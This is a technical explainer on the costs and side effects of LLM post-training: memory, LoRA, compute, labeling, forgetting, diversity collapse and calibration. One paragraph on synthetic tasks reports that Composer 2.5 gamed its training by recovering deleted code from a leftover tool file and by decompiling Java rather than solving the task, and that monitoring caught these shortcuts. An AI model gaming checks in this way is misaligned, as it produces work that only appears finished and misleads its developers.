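Preference tuning and reinforcement learning require additional models. A frozen model needs memory only for its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, while a second model being trained needs the full 16 bytes. The totals below assume that all the models are the same size.

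| Method | Models in memory | Total |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Model in training | 112 GB |
| DPO | Model in training, frozen reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a program that checks answers | Model in training, frozen reference | 126 GB |
| PPO | Model in training, value function in training, frozen reference, frozen reward model | 252 GB |

The reference model doesn't have to be loaded during DPO training. The preference pairs don't change, so a developer can calculate the reference model's probabilities once and save them. Reinforcement learning keeps generating new responses, so the reference model has to stay available unless the developer drops the KL penalty, as the Olmo 3 team did. GRPO and PPO also need at least one more copy of the current model to generate responses, plus the caches.

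PPO needs 252 gigabytes of memory in total, which explains much of DPO's appeal to small teams. It also explains why GRPO became popular for large models, since GRPO removes the value function, which takes up 112 of those gigabytes.

### LoRA and QLoRA

Most of that memory goes to gradients and optimizer averages, so training fewer weights saves a great deal. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two small matrices:

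W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the width of the small matrices, and α is a constant that scales the change. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, the added matrix A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they have 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent of the original matrix. Adding such pairs to every large matrix in a model shaped like LLaMA 7B gives about 40 million weights to train. At 16 bytes each, these take 0.6 gigabytes. With about 14 gigabytes for the frozen original weights, the total is about 14.6 gigabytes, compared with 112 for full fine-tuning.

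QLoRA, a method from 2023, also compresses the frozen weights from 16 bits each to 4. The model's weights then take 3.5 gigabytes, and the total is about 4.1 gigabytes. The software expands the weights whenever it calculates with them, so QLoRA reduces memory use but not the amount of computation. A developer can use it to tune a 30-billion-parameter model on a single consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

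LoRA saves less computing than memory. The model still has to process every token with all its weights and pass the error signal back through them. LoRA avoids only the last third of the work, which is calculating how each original weight should change. For the 4,096-wide matrix at rank 16, LoRA takes 67 percent as many operations as full fine-tuning.

LoRA also saves storage and memory after training. The example's trained matrices, called an adapter, take up about 80 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. A hospital could keep separate adapters for radiology, surgery and billing, and one server could use all three with a single copy of the base model. LoRA also simplifies preference tuning, because switching the adapter off restores the reference model.

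### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines tested whether LoRA's savings reduce performance. It tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate for each setup. On small and medium datasets, high-rank LoRA reduced the loss as quickly as full fine-tuning and to the same level. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, then learned more slowly as they ran out of capacity.

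LoRA's results depended on the setup. It needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, so a developer who reuses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that LoRA is worse. Large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. LoRA had to be applied to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward layers with about the same number of weights (0.25 billion and 0.24 billion, respectively). The original LoRA paper had recommended adapting only the attention layers, which may account for some of the poor results in earlier comparisons.

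For reinforcement learning on math problems, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to how little information each response provides, since a right-or-wrong reward carries at most about one bit. One of their runs used 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights. Supervised text carries roughly one bit per token, so a long response can provide a thousand times as much information. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token, also provides more information per response than a right-or-wrong reward.

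The same reasoning gives a rough way to choose a rank. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, so the 40 million weights in the rank-16 example can store about 80 million bits. The 50 million distinct tokens in the example SFT run contain at most about 50 million bits, so they should fit. This estimate is cautious because it assumes the model memorizes every token, which a useful model doesn't need to do. Measuring how much capacity a task needs is still an open problem.

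A test by Baseten (2025), a company that sells AI computing services, fits this account. Baseten tuned models to write clinical notes. Ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size tested, up to 30,000 examples, but ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000.

Most of these comparisons test models on data similar to the tuning data. Equal loss on such data doesn't guarantee that LoRA and full fine-tuning will behave alike under domain shift or cause the same amount of forgetting.

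### From a tiny share to a large one

The earliest published figures, both from 2022, suggested that tuning needs very little computing. Ouyang and colleagues reported the computing used for InstructGPT in petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). Google reported the computing used to tune Flan-PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, as a share of the computing used for pretraining.

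DeepSeek's models show how quickly this changed at one company. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives GPU-hours for each stage. Khatri and colleagues cite a figure for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives only a minimum share.

| Model and stage | Tuning | Pretraining | Tuning as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
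| InstructGPT, SFT | 4.9 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 0.1% |
| InstructGPT, PPO | 60 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 1.6% |
| Flan-PaLM, instruction tuning | – | – | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, all post-training | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, all post-training | – | – | More than 10% |

The V3 figure understates the cost of developing that model's abilities because it covers only the final training. V3's post-training used reasoning data from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the figure excludes the work of building those models.

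Training R1-Zero involved about 5.3 million responses and took about 68 seconds of GPU time per response. DeepSeek-V3.2 took more computing because its developers first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in six fields, then used those models to produce data for the final model, which they trained for thousands of further steps. Its developers argue that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because too little computing went into post-training.

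Olmo 3 gives the most detailed public breakdown of training costs. Training the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. About 47 days went to the base model and nine to post-training. Ettinger and colleagues later continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs, adding about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000. Assuming all 1,024 GPUs were in use for the original 56 days, post-training cost 19 percent as much as the base model, or 29 percent with the extension.

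That percentage includes work that other reported figures leave out. For SFT, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and choosing checkpoints. The final reinforcement learning runs took about five days, at least one of which was lost to technical problems. A developer who copied the finished recipe could skip much of this work, but one with a new model or new data probably could not. The team says it has to run several experiments because there is less theory to guide post-training than pretraining.

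Other companies spend even more on experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. For two Chinese companies, over periods ending in 2025, they estimate 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The margins of error are wide, but all three companies spent most of the money on something other than training the models they released.

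### When post-training rivals pretraining

Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computing for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers then found they could improve models by using much more computing for reinforcement learning on reasoning. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training would match one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

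On this account, OpenAI probably used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has not published the figures. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) likewise attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training on one base model.

Post-training that uses only 1 percent as much computing as pretraining can grow very quickly at first without adding much to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that computing for this kind of post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and further growth would require a matching increase in the whole training budget. Epoch AI therefore expected the pace to last little more than a year.

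In *Grok 4* (July 2025), xAI announced that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but it did not give the number of operations. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI said it used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, put more computing into post-training its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied. For the later Composer 2.5, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that about 85 percent of all computing went into Cursor's own training, a figure it attributes to a Cursor graphic. That would be nearly six times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor started from. The text of Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives no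 share, and it describes continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so the 85 percent would not all be post-training.

These companies can spend this much because performance keeps improving, but the improvement slows. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, including a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. That one run took more GPU-hours than the table's estimate for pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, and on newer GPUs. They found that the share of problems the model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve as computing C increases:

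R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing needed for half the possible gain, and B is the steepness. Suppose the score starts at 0.20, the ceiling is 0.60 and B is 1. The score then reaches 0.40 at C_mid, 0.52 at four times C_mid and 0.56 at nine times C_mid. Raising the score from 0.52 to 0.56 therefore takes more computing than raising it from 0.20 to 0.52.

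A curve fitted to the first half of the 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half, so a developer can use a shorter run to decide whether a longer one is worth the cost. The shorter run has to be long enough to show the performance ceiling, because some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

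The researchers fitted the curve to scores on problems from the same dataset as the training problems. Scores on a separate math competition also rose as computing increased, but a developer can't use the curve to predict how much another 10,000 GPU-hours would help in law or medicine.

### Paying for labels and tasks

For the cheaper methods, data can cost far more than computing. Lambert estimates that one preference comparison costs $1 to $10 or more from a person and less than one cent from a leading AI model. Kirk and colleagues' reward model for summaries was trained on about 64,000 comparisons. At Lambert's prices, those comparisons would cost $64,000 to $640,000 or more from people and less than $640 from an AI model. The computing for DPO on the same number of pairs costs $7, as shown in the table above.

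AI labels are cheap because each one takes little computation. A 32-billion-parameter judge model performs about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations to process a prompt and two responses totaling 2,500 tokens. Even at 10 percent utilization, that takes less than two seconds on one GPU and costs about a tenth of a cent. The same comparison costs $1.67 if a person paid $20 an hour spends five minutes on it.

Rankings yield more data for the same human labor, since one ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons are less informative than 36 separate judgments because they all come from one rater and the same nine responses to one prompt.

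Cheap labels from an AI judge can also lead to costs later, because the judge's errors affect the whole dataset and finding them may take experts. A hospital that needs doctors to compare summaries will pay well above $10 for difficult cases, but a general-purpose judge may miss an omission that a doctor would catch. A sensible compromise is to buy enough expert labels to test the judge before relying on it for the rest.

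Verifiable rewards need no rater, but developers must supply problems and programs that check the answers. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 complex prompts for V3.2. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor. In one method, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check the result.

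Such tasks are easy to produce in bulk but still need supervision. In one task, Composer 2.5 recovered a deleted part of the program from a file left behind by a code-checking tool, instead of working out the answer. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these shortcuts with monitoring software, and a developer has to count that monitoring as part of the work of producing the data.

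### The running cost of longer reasoning

Training happens once, but reasoning adds computation to every answer. Each generated token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations for a 300-token answer and 56 trillion for a 4,000-token one. A popular service can quickly generate 10 million of the longer answers, which takes about as many operations as the whole reinforcement learning run in the table.

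This matters because reinforcement learning tends to make responses longer. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of its benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer chains of reasoning, with a smaller improvement at any fixed length. If he is right, comparing only training bills understates the expense of reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that new and harder tasks cost a lot per use, and that a developer can't spread this cost over more users. But it adds that hard tasks often need more steps anyway, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. An answer that is expensive this year may therefore be affordable next year, though the newest abilities stay expensive.

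Developers can limit response length during training. DeepSeek's reward for V3.2 includes a penalty for long responses, which the company relaxed for Speciale, a variant meant to test extended reasoning. The Olmo 3 team left long reasoning out of its Instruct models because it judged that speed matters more for typical requests. The larger Instruct model scores about 20 points below the reasoning model on competition math, but that difference would matter little for a task like summarizing a discharge note.

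## What does a model lose when it is tuned?

Tuning can make a model worse at tasks it could do before, make its responses more alike, and make its confidence a less reliable sign of whether it is right. Recent studies of widely used models find that most keep the bulk of their earlier abilities. The loss of variety is often larger, and the effect on confidence varies by model and task.

### The alignment tax

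When OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO, its scores fell below GPT-3's on several public tests. These covered reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the ending of a passage (HellaSwag) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. They worried that a large loss would push people toward more capable but unaligned models.

Their remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, by adding a term to the usual RLHF objective:

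γ × average of log π(z)

Here z is a piece of pretraining text and γ sets its weight, so the model must keep predicting ordinary text well while it learns to increase its reward. This reduced the drop in performance on every test and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raters liked its responses about as much as before.

A larger KL penalty is simpler but worked less well. It sharply reduced the reward, and the SQuAD and DROP scores never fully recovered, probably because the penalty applies only to training prompts.

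### Replay, averaging and LoRA

Developers who tune someone else's model often can't replay its pretraining text, because the text isn't public. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model with public pretraining data. They repeatedly fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on its own best-of-N responses. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

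The researchers tried stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, using LoRA, and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. All four reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Models tuned with LoRA forgot less but also learned less, so a developer who sees little forgetting with LoRA should check how much the model has learned. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every setting. It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data, though that was still only about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

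The model can also write its own replay text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on web text and then fine-tuned it on mathematics. The model forgot least when fine-tuning penalized its KL divergence from the original model on replayed text, whether that text was real or written by the model itself. The experiment weighted replay very heavily and used a tiny model, so it is only a first indication of what would work for an assistant.

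### Counting the answers lost and gained

A model can forget a great deal without its average score changing. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 four-choice questions correctly before tuning. After tuning, it gets 15 of those 70 wrong but answers 15 others correctly. Its score is still 70, but a user who needs one of the 15 lost facts is worse off.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted losses and gains separately for nearly 30 pairs of models, on 12 benchmarks with close to 100 parts. They also corrected for luck. If a model guesses evenly among k choices whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share of questions it will lose by chance is

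(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

In the example this is 0.3/3 × 0.3 = 0.03, so luck accounts for three of the 15 losses and 12 remain. The formula assumes that guesses before and after tuning are independent. A tuned model probably repeats some of its old guesses, in which case the correction removes too much.

The researchers call a loss of 10 to 20 percent of the questions "moderate", a smaller loss "low", and a larger one "high". In the table, "reasoning training" means SFT or reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning.

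| Training | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code or math | Low to moderate | Low |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest for culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in math |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate for knowledge and high for culture | Moderate to high, mainly in math and logic |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | Low | Low, except in math |
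| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | Mixed | Mixed |

This is milder than the severe forgetting reported in many earlier experiments. Larger models and models tuned on a broad mix of data usually forgot less. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on a narrow set of programming data, lost many correct answers in every area. But some of those answers may still be in the models. When the choices included numbers, the OpenCodeReasoner models would give a number where the test required a letter, and other coding models put their answers inside Python programs.

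Harmon and colleagues also tested weight averaging, but got worse results than Lin and colleagues did. Mixing even a little of the base model into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B or OpenThinker3-7B lowered performance, severely for OpenThinker3. They suspect that long training had moved these weights too far from the base model's for averaging to work.

### RL's Razor

SFT and reinforcement learning can bring a model to the same score on a new task but leave it with very different abilities on other tasks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) showed this in *RL's Razor* with Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small assistant. They trained it separately on math problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, using the same prompts for both methods. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common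 sense, general knowledge and coding.

Because forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. At equal accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier performance, while SFT caused substantial losses. The difference was largest in math, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on other tasks.

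Forgetting followed one quantity closely, the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the tuned model π on prompts from the new task:

average over new-task prompts of KL(π₀ ‖ π)

A developer can calculate this without deciding in advance which old abilities to test.

To study the link, the researchers needed many complete training runs, so they built a toy task. They first trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could answer in many different ways and still be fully correct. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning. The size of the change in the weights explained only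 34 to 58 percent. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent, a weaker fit that the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates.

Reinforcement learning moves the model less because it works with answers the model already gives. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives the label "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.1 and the odd labels 0.5 in total. Reinforcement learning samples labels and rewards the even ones. If it removes the odd labels and keeps the even ones in proportion, the new probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the distance moved is

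KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69

No other solution with perfect accuracy is closer. An SFT dataset that labels every even digit "8" also produces perfect accuracy, but the distance is log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning ends at the closest perfect solution. Their proof uses the KL divergence with the tuned model first, whereas the version that best predicted forgetting puts it second. The version in the proof predicted forgetting nearly as well in the toy task, with an R² of 0.93.

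If forgetting depends on distance, SFT on the right data should cause little of it too. The toy task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate which fully correct labels were closest to the network's own. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

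Reinforcement learning's advantage came from on-policy data, not from its use of wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a version trained only on the model's own correct responses behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO that contrasts right and wrong responses from outside sources, behaved like SFT.

### How well the KL account holds up

Other experiments support the advantage of reinforcement learning more firmly than they support the KL explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that SFT on responses from reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting is only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain 27 percent of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), on one dataset more divergence went with more forgetting,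 but on a set of biomedical questions it often went with less forgetting of instruction following. Each of those correlations is based on only six models.

*CFA* reports small losses after reinforcement learning on four text-only models. The largest drop on any one benchmark was 7.2 percent, and the averages changed by less than a point. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 98.3 percent of harmful requests both before and after training on school math problems.

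Harmon and colleagues, however, saw similar forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning. Their comparison is less controlled than the one in *RL's Razor*, because their models came from different developers and differed in data as well as method. It still suggests that data can matter as much as the algorithm.

### Which stage makes responses more alike

A tuned model can keep its abilities and still give nearly the same response every time it gets the same prompt. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces this loss of variety through 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

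| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during SFT, on about 2.3 million examples from just two teacher models. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, which left more variety for DPO to remove. A study of only one version could therefore attribute the loss to a single method, as when Kirk and colleagues traced a loss of variety to RLHF. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less reliable, solving 50 to 61 percent of a set of school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93 percent for Think.

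The wording of Think's stories became more varied while their meanings converged, so counting different words would not have revealed the convergence. A model acting as judge still preferred stories from Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, so each story was better despite the similarity.

Some of the lost variety was in incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions and 57 to 64 percent on math. On two coding tests, 38 percent and less than 10 percent remained.

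Some systems generate many answers and choose the most common one, and this voting helps less when tuning has already removed many of the model's mistakes. On the school math problems, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Where the most common answer was a popular misconception, voting made every model worse.

### Why reinforcement learning favors a few answers

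Developers often rely on the KL penalty to preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective favors collapse even with the penalty. Their argument starts from the best possible model under that objective, the same formula from which DPO follows. For two answers a and b to the same prompt, it gives

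π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × e^((r(a) − r(b))/β)

When β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is small, even a tiny difference in reward can nearly eliminate one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model.

When a program checks the answers, correct solutions often get equal rewards, which leave their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference model produces one correct solution nine times as often as another, the ratio stays at nine to one, whatever the value of β. To fix this, the researchers give the rarer solution extra reward. According to the formula, a bonus of β × log 9, or 0.22 with β = 0.1, makes the two equally likely. In their experiments, rewards adjusted on this principle increased variety without lowering quality.

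*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Both accounts imply that adjusting the strength of the penalty can't completely solve the problem.

Training for too long makes the problem worse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 math model on problems with checkable answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, the share of difficult test problems it solved in one attempt went from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

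If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1/8 and k = 256, that chance is almost 1. Further training on such a problem can't extend what the model can solve, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already prefers. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its success rate over 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Reinforcement learning can therefore add new solutions, even though standard training loses some.

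### More good answers to choose from

For many uses, variety matters only among acceptable answers. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, asked models to write programs for 108 open-ended tasks. They counted two programs as different if their outputs differed on the same test inputs, and ignored programs that crashed or returned nothing.

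Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models wrote less varied working programs than base and SFT models, but so many more of their programs worked that they produced more variety overall. Suppose a base model writes 100 programs, of which 20 run and 18 of those are distinct. A tuned model also writes 100, of which 80 run and 40 of those are distinct. The tuned model's working programs are more alike, but a user has 40 different ones to choose from instead of 18. The study set a low bar for quality, since a program only had to run. The researchers also found more variety from preference-tuned models in creative writing, where a language model judged both quality and similarity.

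### Whether a prompt can bring variety back

When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without reasoning first, its answers remained about as similar to one another as before, while accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on six tests with checkable answers. They conclude that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights. They did not test prompts that directly ask for several different answers.

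Training a model to favor one set of values can also weaken its ability to answer from another when prompted. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas in which each of two choices reflects a different cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side and tested whether the models could still answer from the other when told to. At the start of training, they usually could. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instruction said, including on topics absent from the training data. When the models answered in their own words, the ability lasted longer but eventually declined too.

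The models failed mostly because they had become worse at recognizing which choice matched the requested value, not because they refused. A little extra tuning on that recognition task restored much of their flexibility without changing which side they favored by default. The original tuning was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary assistants probably lose less. Still, the results show that a prompt can't always undo a preference that tuning has put into the weights.

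### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. Researchers usually take the confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. They then group the answers by confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and accuracy, which gives the expected calibration error. Suppose a model is 90 percent confident in 50 answers and gets 35 right, and 60 percent confident in another 50 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is 0.10.

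In the best-known early result, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this work as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF can harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percent and calibration error by 13.1 percent. Adding the chat template, which is how most people use these models, raised the error by another 2.7 percent.

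Tuning doesn't always harm calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned models on sorting 500 requests by purpose. Five of the tuned models were less well calibrated than their base models, and three were better. For Qwen2.5-3B, calibration error fell from 0.220 to 0.085. Base models can also be badly calibrated. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), their confidence in the meaning of their answers is well calibrated when they answer math questions directly, but they become underconfident when they reason first.

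Training for reward pushes a model toward overconfidence. Suppose the evidence makes answer A 70 percent likely and B 30 percent. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model assigns them those probabilities. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, sampling answers with those probabilities gives an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while always choosing A gives 0.70. Reward therefore pushes the probability of A toward 1, even though the evidence still supports only 0.7.

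Ordinary benchmarks also encourage guessing, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with only 10 percent confidence in an answer therefore raises its expected score by guessing. If a test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model's confidence was above 50 percent.

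## Does instruction tuning make a model more robust to domain shift?

Instruction tuning helps with some kinds of domain shift, but the evidence is weak for a change of subject, which matters most to many developers. FLAN and T0 handled tasks that weren't in their tuning data, but those tests covered familiar subjects. Later studies compare base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models on specialized questions, reworded prompts and disrupted reasoning. The tuned version is usually a finished assistant that has been through several training stages, so most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of those stages.

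### Clinical calculations

In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested a change of subject directly by comparing eight base models, with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to their tuned versions. One of their four tests, MedCalc, has about 1,000 clinical calculations, including risk scores, dosages and dates. The models had to reason step by step without a worked example, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 20 attempts was correct.

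| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| SmolLM-3B | 61.9% | 39.3% |
| Llama3-3B | 62.1% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama3-70B | 51.7% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0% | 65.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2% | 70.1% |

The base version scored higher than the instruction-tuned version in six of the eight pairs, by 6.8 points for Llama3-70B. The instruction-tuned version scored higher for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1. When the prompt included one worked example, the base version scored higher in every pair except the smallest.

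However, base models had an even larger lead on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems and involves no unfamiliar subject. Without worked examples, Kimi-K2's base version solved 98.9 percent of these problems and its tuned version only 67.6 percent. With eight examples in the prompt, the tuned version reached 95.8 percent. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on examples to reason well. But the tuned Kimi-K2 also solved 94.2 percent of the much harder problems in Math-500, so it is unlikely that a third of the school problems were too hard for it. A more likely cause is the output format. Tuned models were told to give their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format, while base models answered in ordinary text, from which a small helper model extracted the answers.

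The researchers also used Math-Perturb Hard, which alters math problems so that a memorized solution method no longer works. This change is closer to a new rule than to a new subject. The tuned Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2 percent on Math-500 to 76.3 percent on the altered problems, and the tuned Llama3-70B fell from 59.8 to 22.2 percent. The paper has no scores for base models on the altered problems, so these drops don't show whether tuning made the models more fragile.

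### How the comparison favored base models

The two versions of each model made their 20 attempts in different ways. For a base model, the researchers took the 20 most probable first tokens, started one attempt with each, and then always chose the most probable next token. This guarantees 20 different beginnings. For a tuned model, they drew tokens at random with a temperature of 0.05. Temperature T changes the odds between two tokens with probabilities p and q to

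(p/q)^(1/T)

If one token has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4 at a temperature of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.05, they become 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, so the tuned model's 20 attempts would have been nearly identical in many cases.

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds favors models whose attempts vary. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem, 20 independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 88 percent, while 20 identical attempts leave it at 10 percent. Post-training already tends to make responses more alike, and the low temperature removed much of the remaining variety. Munjal and colleagues left testing tuned models with the base models' method for future work.

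Varied attempts help most when there are few possible answers. Many clinical risk scores are small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts may include the right score by luck. This could explain why the base version led in all eight pairs on the risk questions but in only five on laboratory values.

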